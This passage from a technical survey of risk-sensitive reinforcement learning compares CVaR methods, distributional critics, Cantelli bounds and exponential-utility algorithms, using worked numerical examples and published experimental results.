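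They demonstrated the problem in a maze where the short route to the goal passes a guard post. Reaching the goal adds 16 to the return, and each step subtracts 1, up to 32 in total. A guard is present in 20% of runs, and passing it subtracts a random amount that averages 32. The short route has the higher mean return, but the long one has the higher CVaR at α = 5%. During training, the standard CVaR method took the long route in up to half of its runs. None of those runs was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer the long route. In most updates, the worst runs reached neither the guard nor the goal and all returned −32.

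### Changing what the agent samples

One remedy, called importance sampling, is to create dangerous situations more often during training and give each one proportionally less weight. If a simulator made C's disaster happen in 20% of runs instead of 1%, each disaster would count for one twentieth as much. The average would stay correct, and a batch of 100 runs would almost certainly include some disasters. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) used importance sampling to estimate CVaR faster.

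Greenberg and colleagues train a sampler to shift the simulator's settings towards those that produced the worst returns, while 20% of each batch still comes from the original settings. They prove that sampling exactly from the worst fraction α of runs would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by at least a factor of 1/α, which cancels the loss from ignoring the other runs.

This makes disasters more frequent but doesn't fix the blindness to success. The method, CeSoR, therefore also starts with α = 1, which includes every run, and gradually lowers it to the target over the first 80% of training. In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when both changes were used. With the sampler alone it still missed that route, and with the gradual lowering of α alone it learned the short one.

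In a driving test with α = 1%, the agent followed an erratic car for 30 seconds. The car braked hard in about 4% of runs. CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with the baselines, by keeping a larger distance and using the accelerator and brake less. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than an agent that ignored risk. In a third test, on allocating servers, the standard method kept eight servers running all the time, whereas CeSoR kept five and added more when demand rose.

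To use this method, someone must be able to control the training conditions and decide which of them the sampler may vary. The sampler can't produce a danger that the simulator doesn't contain. Greenberg and colleagues also kept the correction weights between 1/5 and 5 for stability, which introduces a bias. An event that the sampler makes 20 times as common should have a weight of 1/20, but the limit raises it to 1/5, so the event counts four times as much as it should.

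### Capping good returns

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every run but treat any return G above a cap as equal to the cap. The agent then maximises the ordinary mean of min(G, cap). They prove that this gives an optimal CVaR policy if the cap equals the VaR of such a policy. Because min(G, z) equals z − max(z − G, 0), a policy that maximises the mean of min(G, z) for a fixed z also maximises Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula at that z.

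A run that reaches the cap now counts as a success, so the agent can learn from it. The method also works with standard algorithms, because the agent can split the capped return into per-step rewards. Mead and colleagues used PPO, a common policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in one update.

Nobody knows the right cap in advance. For the four policies at α = 5%, the right cap is 9, which gives D the highest capped mean. With a cap of 8, A and D tie. With a cap above about 9.55, C has a higher capped mean than D, and at 12 the capped means are 11.48 for C and 9.3 for D. Mead and colleagues move the cap gradually towards the VaR of the agent's recent runs. This works if the agent is already close to D, but an agent that mostly picks C will measure a VaR of 12 and keep picking C.

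They also set a minimum cap, usually just above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, so that the agent doesn't get stuck in a flat tail. In a version of the guard maze with α = 5%, all six training runs found the best route. PPO trained on only the worst 5% of runs found it in two out of six, and the original CVaR gradient never reached the goal. In a driving task, capping and the PPO baseline performed similarly, except that two of the baseline's eight training runs failed. (Mead and colleagues left those two out of the main plot and showed them in an appendix.)

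Results in the mazes depended heavily on the minimum cap. Setting it to the theoretically correct value led agents to the short route, which is easier to discover, while a lower value gave them time to find the long one. In a lunar-landing game, a minimum based on doing nothing didn't work consistently, so Mead and colleagues used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train. Capping also makes the agent indifferent to improvements above the cap, so D's occasional 40 would not count in its favour.

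### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to α. Their objective is a weighted sum of CVaR and this average. The sum still equals CVaR, but the VaR term gives the agent a different way to estimate the gradient. Unlike static CVaR, VaR allows a form of dynamic programming that lets the agent learn from every run.

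The method requires a critic that estimates the quantiles of the return from each state. At the start of a run, the agent draws a random level below α, say 3%, and looks up the return at that level, say 5. If the first reward is 2, the remaining rewards must total 3 to reach 5 (ignoring discounting), so the agent finds the level at which the next state's quantile is 3 and continues from there. At the 3% level, the policy update gives an action a weight of +0.03 if it leads to a better result than the quantile and −0.97 if it leads to a worse one. Good runs therefore also affect the policy, but each has a much smaller effect than a bad run.

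Luo and Delage tested the method on a maze, lunar landing and a balancing pendulum, with batches of 20 runs and ten training runs per method. At α = 10%, the ordinary CVaR gradient uses only two runs from each batch, and it failed to learn a reasonable policy in the maze. Return capping earned high returns there but didn't always find the safe route, while the new method found it quickly. In lunar landing, only the new method eventually landed on the safe side nearly every time. A competing method, which predicts whether a run will end in the tail and reweights its rewards, failed in both tasks. Luo and Delage ran all the methods in their own setup, without PPO's limits on policy changes, so their results for return capping aren't directly comparable with those of Mead and colleagues.

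Luo and Delage don't know whether the method's VaR updates converge from an arbitrary start. A designer can reduce the weight of these updates to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient and its guarantees. The final policy also chooses actions based only on the current state, so it can't adjust its caution to the reward it has already collected.

### A bound from the mean and variance

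Some designers want to limit the probability of a bad outcome rather than its average size. Estimating a 2% failure rate by counting failures also wastes most runs. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead bound the probability using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the return, which they can estimate from every run. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, and any k above 0:

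P(G ≤ μ − k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

To ensure that the return falls below a limit ℓ with probability at most p, it is enough to require

μ − σ √( (1 − p)/p ) ≥ ℓ

For p = 2%, the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations above the limit. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. A policy that meets this condition also satisfies the corresponding limit on CVaR.

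This safety margin can exclude many acceptable policies. Suppose a designer allows returns below −10 in at most 2% of runs. All four invented policies meet this requirement, since only C returns less than −10, and only in 1% of runs. But μ − 7σ is −14.4 for B, −24.7 for C and −53 for D, so the bound accepts only A. It rejects D because of its returns of 40, the same fault that made plain variance rank D last.

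Tangri and Calliess tested their algorithm, Canary, on three tasks with separate rewards and safety costs. Canary limits the size of each policy change, which also limits how much an update can violate the safety constraint, as long as the estimates are accurate. The table compares Canary with a method that limits CVaR and with PPO, which ignores safety. A training run counts as safe if its violation rate averaged 2% or less over the second half of the run.

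| Task | Method | Violation rate | Safe training runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a limited battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR limit | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1321 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR limit | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| Crossing an icy lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
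| | CVaR limit | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every task, but also a lower reward than the CVaR method. In the second task, the two were safe equally often, and the CVaR method earned 60% more reward. A less cautious bound could recover some of the reward, but it would need assumptions about the distribution. Assuming a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have understated the walking robot's failure rate by a factor of about two million.

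In theory, Canary has the advantage that its estimates don't become noisier as p shrinks, provided that most runs incur some cost. This advantage disappears if only one run in 100 has any cost. The agent also has to estimate the mean and variance from runs it has seen. If a batch of C's runs includes no disaster, the measured standard deviation is zero, and C passes the test for any limit up to 12.

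## Critics that learn the whole distribution of returns

Each actor-critic algorithm described so far needs a critic that estimates a quantity specific to one criterion, such as a second moment for variance or an expected shortfall for CVaR. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the critic to estimate the whole distribution of returns, so the agent can calculate many criteria from the same critic.

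### The distributional Bellman equation

Let G(s, a) be the random return of a run that starts in state s with action a and then follows the policy. It satisfies

G(s, a) = R + γ G(S′, A′)

where the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. For example, suppose an action earns 1 and leads to a state from which the remaining return is 0 or 10 with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the return is then 1 or 10 with equal probability. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

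For a fixed policy, repeatedly applying the distributional Bellman equation brings any first guess at the return distribution closer to the true one. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos proved this in 2017 for the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions. The guarantee fails when the agent also improves its policy. Two policies can have the same mean return but very different distributions, so the estimated distribution may keep changing as the agent switches between them, even though the means converge.

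### Learning quantiles

A critic can't store an arbitrary distribution, so Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning With Quantile Regression*, had it learn a fixed number of quantiles. With four, the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%, the midpoints of the four quarters. The critic learns them with the quantile loss, the same penalty that works for forecasts of VaR. An estimate at level p changes by

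η ( p − share of targets below the estimate )

It stops moving when a share p of the targets lies below it, which makes it the p-quantile.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 and the critic's quantiles for the next state and action are 0, 4, 6 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the targets are 1, 4.6, 6.4 and 10. With a step size of η = 0.8, the update is:

| Level | Old estimate | Targets below it | Change | New estimate |
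|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 3 | 1 of 4 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| 37.5% | 5 | 2 of 4 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| 62.5% | 7 | 3 of 4 | −0.1 | 6.9 |
| 87.5% | 9 | 3 of 4 | +0.1 | 9.1 |

The targets average 5.5 and the old estimates 6, so an ordinary critic would simply lower its value. The quantile critic lowers its mean too, but also widens the distribution. (Most implementations use a smoothed loss that takes smaller steps when an estimate is close to a target.)

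Learning the distribution of returns improved results even for agents that used only its mean to choose actions. On Atari games, Munos (2019) lists a median score of 79% for DQN, a standard method that learns only mean returns, and 193% for a version that learns quantiles.

### The risk measure becomes a setting

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) gave the network the level p as an extra input, so it can estimate the quantile at any level. The agent can act on the mean by drawing levels uniformly between 0 and 1 and averaging the estimated quantiles, or on 5% CVaR by drawing the levels between 0 and 0.05 instead. Every distortion measure corresponds to some way of drawing levels, so a designer can change the risk measure without changing the network.

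A trained agent can't switch risk measures freely, because the critic's return distributions are based on how the agent acted in training. If a designer changes α afterwards, the agent evaluates each action by the new measure, but with distributions that are still based on choosing later actions by the old one. The agent needs more training to correct them.

Distributional soft actor-critic, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *DSAC*, brings the idea to continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints. It builds on soft actor-critic, a method that rewards the policy for acting randomly so that it keeps exploring. The critic's target is

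R + γ [ G(S′, A′) − τ log π(A′|S′) ]

where τ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates for each quantile, because a single critic tends to overestimate. The actor then moves its actions in the direction that raises the chosen risk score plus the bonus. Switching from the mean to CVaR or a variance penalty changes only how the actor combines the quantiles.

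However, the critic learns a return that includes the bonus. Since the bonus is larger for unlikely actions, the critic treats the agent's own random choices as good or bad luck. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, argue that the risk measure should apply only to the rewards, and suggest estimating the rewards and the bonus separately.

### Lim and Malik's objection

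In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), Lim and Malik showed that the obvious way to use such a critic, choosing the action with the best CVaR in each state, may optimise neither static nor nested CVaR.

One of their counterexamples has two stages. With probability 0.8, the first stage gives a reward of 1 and the run ends. Otherwise it gives no reward, and the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.01 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's CVaR at α = 10% is 0, so the agent takes the 0.01. But if it always gambled, only 4% of all runs would return 0 and the rest would return 1, for a static CVaR of 0.6 at the same α. Taking the 0.01 gives a static CVaR of 0.01 and a lower mean, 0.80 instead of 0.96.

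The mistake is to apply the 10% level again at the second stage. Only 20% of runs reach that stage, so the worst 10% of all runs can include up to half of them. At a level of 50%, the gamble scores 0.6 and the agent would take it.

In another counterexample, the agent chooses at the start between a sure 0.01 and playing both stages with the gamble at the end. In the critic's learned distribution, the gamble fails in only 4% of runs, so the agent plays, which is the right choice under static CVaR. Under nested CVaR, the agent should take the sure 0.01, because the second stage has a value of 0 and 20% of runs reach it, which makes the value of playing both stages 0. The method's choice therefore differs from the optimal choice under static CVaR in one task and under nested CVaR in the other.

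Such a method could converge to the wrong policy, so a proof of convergence wouldn't answer the objection. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) gives a condition under which a risk-adjusted distributional recursion converges, but says this is not a complete theory of dynamic risk.

### The correction and its gaps

Lim and Malik's correction uses the threshold s from the CVaR actor-critic, which tracks how much the run still has to earn:

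1. At the start, choose the action with the highest CVaR and set s to the α-quantile of its return.
2. After each reward, update s.
3. In each later state, choose the action with the smallest average shortfall, E[ max(s − G(S, a), 0) ].

The agent stores s with each experience, and training uses the same rule to choose the next action. The critic doesn't take s as an input, so it still learns only one distribution for each state and action.

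In the first counterexample, a critic that predicts the agent will gamble puts the 10% quantile at 1. If the first stage pays nothing, the average shortfall is 0.2 for the gamble and 0.99 for the sure amount, so the agent gambles. But a critic that predicts the agent will take the sure amount puts the quantile at 0.01. The average shortfall is then 0.002 for the gamble and zero for the sure amount, so the agent takes the sure amount, as the critic predicted. An agent got stuck at policy C in the same way.

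Lim and Malik's proofs don't rule this out. They assume that the best CVaR policy is unique and depends only on the current state. Given suitable thresholds and a further condition on the states they lead to, that policy's return distribution is a fixed point of the corrected recursion. However, nobody has shown that learning reaches this fixed point from every starting point. When the best policy also depends on past rewards, one distribution per state and action is generally not enough. Stored thresholds can also become outdated as the policy changes.

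The corrected method still did better in their experiments. In the simplest one, the agent chooses three times between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Independent risks partly cancel out over three steps, so always choosing the riskier reward is best when α is above about 63%. But an agent that judges each state separately already switches to the safer reward in the last state when α is below about 83%. The corrected method had a higher CVaR at every level tested.

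Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using simulated prices for ten large American companies. On real prices from 2016 to 2019, the corrected method again did better, especially at low α, though each stock was tested on only ten 100-day periods. In the Atari game *Asterix*, with α = 25%, choosing actions by CVaR in each state gave a lower mean and a lower CVaR than ignoring risk. The corrected method had the best CVaR, but each method had only three training runs.

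### Weighting quantiles of the whole run

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, extended the static approach to spectral measures, which weight the p-quantile of the return by w(p). CVaR needs only a threshold z to become an average over runs. A spectral measure needs a whole curve h, whose slope at the p-quantile is w(p). Since a quantile critic estimates these quantiles anyway, the algorithm can alternate between two steps:

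1. Build h from the critic's quantiles for the start state.
2. Keep h fixed and train the agent to maximise E[h(G)], with the reward and discount so far included in the state.

Their actor-critic version uses the same two steps. To learn from a quantile of the remaining return, the actor adds the reward so far, finds where the total would rank among all runs, and applies the weight for that rank. Each weight therefore depends on the return of the whole run, which avoids the mistake shown in Lim and Malik's counterexamples.

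The level of risk aversion appears to change when seen from a later state. In one of Moghimi and Ku's examples, a level of 40% at the start becomes 50% in one of the next states and 25% in the other. They use these levels only to explain a finished policy, because Hau and colleagues showed that choosing actions by them does not reliably find the best policy.

Moghimi and Ku prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but it can still stop improving before the agent finds the best policy. Suppose the objective is half the mean plus half the 5% CVaR. A curve built from policy C's returns gives C a score of 6.54 and D a score of −14.95, so the agent keeps C, even though D's true score is 10.55. For CVaR, an algorithm can avoid this problem by trying every threshold. Moghimi and Ku think the equivalent search over curves would take too much computation.

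Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, do try every threshold. Their critic learns an ordinary mean for each state and threshold instead of a distribution. Earlier methods of this kind penalised the shortfall only at the end of the run, which makes learning slow. In tasks that never end, their recursion can even settle on a value of zero for every state. Muni and colleagues instead reward the agent at each step by

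max(s, 0) − max(s − R, 0)

The agent receives the amount by which the reward R reduces the remaining shortfall. If the shortfall is 8 and R is 2, the agent receives 2, but if the shortfall is only 1, it receives 1. The recursion converges to the correct values from any bounded starting guess, and one training run gives policies for all values of α. But the critic has to cover a grid of thresholds in every state, and a coarse grid adds error.

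### Experiments with static measures

Moghimi and Ku's results favour static measures, but less clearly than the theory does. In *Beyond CVaR*, agents traded an asset whose simulated price tends to return to a long-run mean. With α = 50%, the static method had a CVaR of 0.27, compared with 0.14 for choosing actions by CVaR in each state. With α = 20%, choosing in each state gave a slightly better CVaR (−0.17 versus −0.21) but a lower mean return (0.40 versus 0.56).

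In a windy lunar-landing game, an algorithm trained to maximise 20% CVaR scored −13.5 on that measure. The same algorithm scored −8.1 when it maximised the mean, and −2.9 when it gave the mean and CVaR equal weight. Blindness to success would explain this order, but the scores had standard deviations of 14 to 21 points across five training runs, so the order could also be due to chance.

The actor-critic version was tested on simulated robots with random penalties. The half-cheetah, for instance, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step it ran too fast. The objective weighted the 20% CVaR by 0.8 and the mean by 0.2. The table shows the 20% CVaR, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. TD3 is an actor-critic method with a deterministic actor.

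| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, risk-neutral | 76 | 95 | 67 |
| TD3, static measure | 93 | 99 | 94 |
| Distributional soft actor-critic, risk-neutral | 68 | 53 | 31 |
| Distributional soft actor-critic, measure applied in each state | 70 | 47 | 27 |

The static measure raised TD3's score in all three tasks, while applying the measure in each state lowered the other method's score in two. TD3 was already ahead without any risk measure, so comparing the second row with the last would exaggerate the static measure's benefit. In a fairer test on the trading task, Moghimi and Ku changed only how TD3 applied the measure. The version that applied it in each state was more cautious and earned less on average.

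The convergence proof for the actor-critic covers only finite numbers of states and actions, not the neural networks used in the tests. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) cites such weak guarantees as a reason to use exponential utility instead.

### How well the critic sees the tail

A critic with too few quantiles can miss a rare disaster. With 20 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest level is 2.5%, and every quantile of policy C is 12. The critic therefore estimates C's 5% CVaR as 12 instead of 1.6, and its mean as 12 instead of 11.48. With 100 quantiles, the number Lim and Malik used, the lowest level is 0.5%. The correct value at that level is −40, which gives exactly the right CVaR.

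But the critic still has to learn that quantile. Suppose it stores the quantiles in a table, uses a step size of 0.1, and starts with the 0.5% estimate just below 12. In 1,000 runs, about ten disasters lower the estimate by 1.0, while 990 good runs raise it by 0.5. At that rate, the estimate takes about 104,000 runs to reach −40, and until then the critic overestimates C's CVaR. A larger step size would speed this up but make the estimate noisier.

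In one of Moghimi and Ku's failures, agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data, and adding the static measure to a version of TD3 lowered the hopper's 20% CVaR from 57 to 43. Moghimi and Ku suspect that noisy low quantiles were the cause. They scored the finished policies but did not compare the critics' quantiles with the true ones, so the size of the quantile errors is unknown. They also used tail levels of 10% or more, so their results provide little evidence about disasters as rare as C's.

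## Exponential utility and the entropic criterion

A distributional critic learns many numbers for each state. Exponential utility needs only one, because it has a recursion almost as simple as the one for the mean. Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought it to Markov decision processes in 1972, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. An agent with this utility values a return G at −exp(−βG), where β above 0 sets its risk aversion. Each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, and each extra unit of loss costs more. The entropic criterion converts the expected utility back into units of reward:

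−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

The conversion doesn't change the order of any two policies, so maximising the criterion means making E[exp(−βG)] as small as possible.

### A Bellman equation that multiplies

Let x(s) be the average of exp(−βG) over runs that start in state s. Without discounting, the return is one reward plus the return G′ from the next state, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

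exp(−βG) = exp(−βR) exp(−βG′)

By the Markov property, the last factor can give way to its average from the next state, so

x(s) = E[ exp(−βR) x(S′) ]

For example, suppose an action earns 1 and leads with equal probability to a state with a guaranteed remaining return of 0 or one with a guaranteed remaining return of 10. With β = 0.1, x is 1 in the first of these states and 0.368 in the second. The state before them has x = 0.905 × 0.684 = 0.619, which converts to a certainty equivalent of 4.80, compared with a mean return of 6.

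The agent finds the best policy by picking the action with the lowest x in each state. This works because exp(−βR) is always positive, so a lower x in the next state can only lower x in the current one. Variance lacks this property, which is why a mean-variance agent declined a free reward after a lucky coin toss. An agent with exponential utility always takes the reward. Its past rewards multiply x for both options by the same factor, so, unlike a CVaR agent, it doesn't need to remember them.

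### Where variance stops standing in

For small β, the entropic criterion is approximately a mean-variance score:

E[G] − (β/2) Var(G) + O(β²)

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh print the coefficient of the variance as 1/β instead of β/2, which would make the penalty grow as the agent became less risk-averse. With the correct coefficient and β = 0.1, the four invented policies score as follows:

| Policy | Mean − (β/2) × variance | Entropic criterion |
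|---|---|---|
| A: always 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B: 12, rarely 0 | 10.15 | 9.91 |
| C: 12, very rarely −40 | 10.14 | 1.69 |
| D: 9, sometimes 40 | 7.78 | 10.00 |

The approximation is close for B but overstates C by more than 8. The terms it leaves out depend on the asymmetry of the distribution and the weight of its tails. For C, the variance term subtracts 1.34, and the next two terms subtract 2.27 and 2.84. For D, the next term adds 3.57 because D's rare outcome is good.

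Unlike the variance penalty, the entropic criterion can rank B above C without ranking D below A. It ranks D first at every β. C falls below B once β exceeds about 0.035, and below A once β exceeds about 0.066.

### Borkar's algorithms

In an undiscounted task that never ends, the total reward has no limit. Vivek Borkar therefore worked with the long-run certainty equivalent per step. Each further step multiplies the average of exp(−βG) by roughly the same factor Λ, so the Bellman equation becomes

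Λ x(s) = E[ exp(−βR) x(S′) ]

and the certainty equivalent per step is −(1/β) log Λ.

Borkar's actor-critic, from *A Sensitivity Formula for Risk-Sensitive Cost and the Actor–Critic Algorithm* (2001), has a fast critic that estimates x and a slower actor that changes the policy. The sensitivity formula gives the effect of the policy's parameters on Λ, and so does the job that the policy gradient theorem does for the mean. *Q-Learning for Risk-Sensitive Control* (2002) needs no separate actor. The agent keeps one number for each state and action, and after every step makes the update

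x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + η [ exp(−βR) min_b x(S′, b) / x(s₀, a₀) − x(s, a) ]

where (s₀, a₀) is a fixed reference pair. Dividing by the reference entry stops the numbers from growing or shrinking for ever, and that entry itself settles at Λ.

This update needs just one observed transition, because the equation for x contains only an ordinary average. The equation in reward units takes the logarithm of an average. An agent that instead averaged the logarithms of individual samples would get the plain mean, with no risk aversion.

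Both algorithms store a table, which restricts them to small problems. They also avoid discounting, which changes the problem more than one might expect.

### What discounting does to β

With discounting, the return is R + γG′, so

exp(−βG) = exp(−βR) exp(−βγG′)

The agent must evaluate the next state with risk aversion βγ, the one after with βγ², and so on, because discounting makes later gains and losses smaller. S. C. Jaquette described this schedule in 1976. At β = 0.1, an agent prefers A's certain 8 to C. If γ = 0.9 and the same choice comes after ten steps without reward, C's loss of 40 is only 14 when discounted to the start. The effective β is then 0.035, and the agent prefers C, which scores 10.6 to A's 8.

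The best policy can therefore change over time even though the environment doesn't. Jaquette showed that some optimal policy eventually stops changing, but when it stops depends on quantities the agent usually doesn't know. For known environments, Kumar and colleagues (2019) and Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) get around this by using a risk-neutral policy from some step k onwards and working backwards to find the earlier steps. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, object that this ignores the remaining risk aversion of βγᵏ. At γ = 0.9, this risk aversion drops below 1% of β after 44 steps, so the objection matters mainly when γ is close to 1 or the later stakes are very large.

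Evan Porteus had proposed a different criterion in 1975, which keeps risk aversion fixed at every step. When the reward depends only on the state and action, it is

v(s) = R − (γ/β) log E[ exp(−β v(S′)) ]

(Porteus's version has βγ in place of β, which only relabels the constant.) This is a nested risk measure. Each application of the recursion multiplies any error by at most γ, so the recursion has exactly one solution, and a stationary policy is optimal.

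Thoppe and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can take a safe action for a reward of 0 or a risky one for a reward of 1. The risky action has a 1% chance of leading to a state that gives −10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risk because its value is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for staying safe one more step. Under the nested criterion with β = 0.1, the risky action has a value of −47.6 and the safe action 0, so the agent always stays safe. Under the static criterion with the same initial risk aversion, the agent also starts with the safe action, but after nearly 40 steps its risk aversion has faded enough that it starts taking the risk.

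The nested criterion can also be too cautious by the static standard. In another of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, each followed by a reward of either 4 or nothing. The first action gives no immediate reward and a 50% chance of the 4, while the second gives 0.5 immediately and a 25% chance of the 4. At β = 1, the nested criterion favours the second action for every γ, despite its lower mean. The static criterion favours the first once γ is close enough to 1, and the shortfall from always choosing the second grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

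Thoppe and colleagues and Jonnalagadda and colleagues both prove that a risk-averse agent's nested value never exceeds its static one. An agent that maximises the nested value is therefore maximising a lower bound, though often a loose one. For rewards that span a range k, Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that the two values differ by at most

βγk² / ( 8 (1 − γ²)(1 − γ)² )

With β = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this comes to 5.9, while returns can only lie between 0 and 10. But for tasks that always end and have no negative rewards, Thoppe and colleagues show that the gap between the best values of the two criteria shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ.

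### Why exponential critics are unstable

Thoppe and colleagues give two learning algorithms for the nested criterion. The first works like Borkar's, but moves x(s, a) towards exp(−βR) [min_b x(S′, b)]^γ. The second is more complex. It stores values in reward units and keeps a second, faster-moving estimate of the average inside the logarithm. Both converge to the right values if the agent keeps visiting every state and action. They also prove that the second algorithm's error after n updates shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n when the updates use independently sampled states and actions.

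Both still need a table. If a neural network replaces it, the exponentials can be too large or too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. At β = 1, a return of −100 gives exp(100), which is too large to represent, and a return of 110 gives exp(−110), which rounds to zero. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) demonstrated this problem on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. In the risk-averse settings, the critic's estimates and gradients were almost zero, so it barely learned. In the risk-seeking settings, which reverse the sign of β, the estimates and gradients were orders of magnitude too large. The agent learned the best policy in only one of the four settings tested.

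Unlimited numerical precision would not remove sampling error. At β = 0.1, C's disaster happens in 1% of runs but contributes 65% of the average of exp(−βG). An agent would need about 4,000 runs to estimate C's certainty equivalent with a standard error of 1. Jonnalagadda and colleagues note that taking the logarithm of a sample mean also makes a risk-averse agent's estimate too optimistic on average.

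### Keeping the critic in logarithms

Granados and Pacheco deal with the numerical problem by having the network output w = log x, so that −w/β is the certainty equivalent. The critic still minimises the squared error between exponentials, because that is what makes single transitions unbiased. If y is the target for w, the gradient is

exp(w) [ exp(w) − exp(y) ] ∇w = exp(w + max(w, y)) f ∇w

where f always lies between −1 and 1. Only the leading exponential can get out of hand. The algorithm subtracts a constant from its exponent for each batch of experience, which rescales the whole update, and clips what is left.

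On CartPole, this version learned the best policy in all four settings, but it doesn't make the weighting any more even. If two states in a batch differ in value by 10 and β = 1, the worse state gets about 500 million times the weight of the better one before clipping. Clipping can reduce this ratio, but then the critic no longer follows the exact gradient of its loss.

The actor and the rest of the design come from TD3. As in distributional soft actor-critic, the critic's target uses the more pessimistic of two critics' estimates. The actor moves each action in the direction that raises −w/β. Granados and Pacheco derive exact policy gradients for the entropic criterion. These gradients average over states as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are. The practical actor averages over stored experience instead and drops a term that is hard to estimate. Granados and Pacheco prove that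 small steps along this approximate gradient still improve the policy if it has a separate entry for every state, which a neural network doesn't. Their theorems also concern an undiscounted total, but the critic's target multiplies the next state's w by γ. The algorithm's objective is therefore Porteus's nested criterion.

In the main experiment, three simulated robots could earn reward by moving in either direction, but one direction led to a region with random rewards added. The new method learned to avoid that region. It earned returns comparable to those of a method that penalises reward volatility, and had better results on the four-legged robot. It also beat an earlier exponential actor-critic by Noorani, Mavridis and Baras in all three tasks.

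This is good evidence that the stabilised critic works, but we can infer little from it about rare disasters. The added rewards were normally distributed with mean zero, and for normal returns the entropic criterion is exactly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. The agent could also avoid the noise without lowering its average reward. Granados and Pacheco warn that their measures may not stabilise learning in every setting.

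### A relaxed critic and its hidden bonus

Jonnalagadda and colleagues remove the exponential from the critic altogether. Their algorithm, Relaxed Risk-Sensitive Actor-Critic, is for the nested criterion and also works with w = −βv. It relies on an inequality by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, related to the relative-entropy form of the entropic criterion:

log E[exp(w(S′))] ≥ E_q[w(S′)] − KL(q‖p)

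Here p is the true distribution of the next state and q can be any other. The two sides are equal when q gives extra probability to bad next states in the right proportion. Since the agent doesn't know p, the algorithm learns a model q from experience and replaces the last term with the log-probability that q gives to the observed next state. The critic's target becomes

y = −βR + γ [ w(S′) + log q(S′|S) ]

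But the model learns to predict the next state, so q approaches p instead of the pessimistic distribution that would make the inequality tight. Once q equals p, the term E_q[w(S′)] is an ordinary mean and the risk aversion is gone. The remaining term is −H, where H is the entropy of the next state, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that the critic then does standard temporal-difference learning with this extra term, which they describe as a penalty on noisy transitions whether β is positive or negative.

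That description is right for w. But the actor compares policies by −w/β, and for a risk-averse agent the division turns the penalty into a bonus of γH/β per step. The effect on the four policies at β = 0.1, treating each as one undiscounted transition, is large:

| Policy | Entropic criterion | Relaxed critic when q = p |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 9.91 | 14.05 |
| C | 1.69 | 12.04 |
| D | 10.00 | 15.35 |

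C's score is higher than any return it can produce, and A is now last. The bonus also grows as β shrinks. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of data removes the bias and that it vanishes only if transitions are deterministic, which leaves the agent no risk to avoid.

Their other guarantees don't fix this problem. They prove that alternating between evaluating and improving a policy finds the best nested value when the environment is known and there is no relaxation. For the relaxed critic with linear features, they prove that the squared error in its parameters falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but this error is measured from the minimum of a regularised loss, not from the true value. The proof also requires the regularisation weight, which pulls the parameters towards zero, to be above a threshold. The actor uses Spall's original method of comparing two policies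 nudged in opposite directions, and it converges to a stationary point of whatever the critic estimates.

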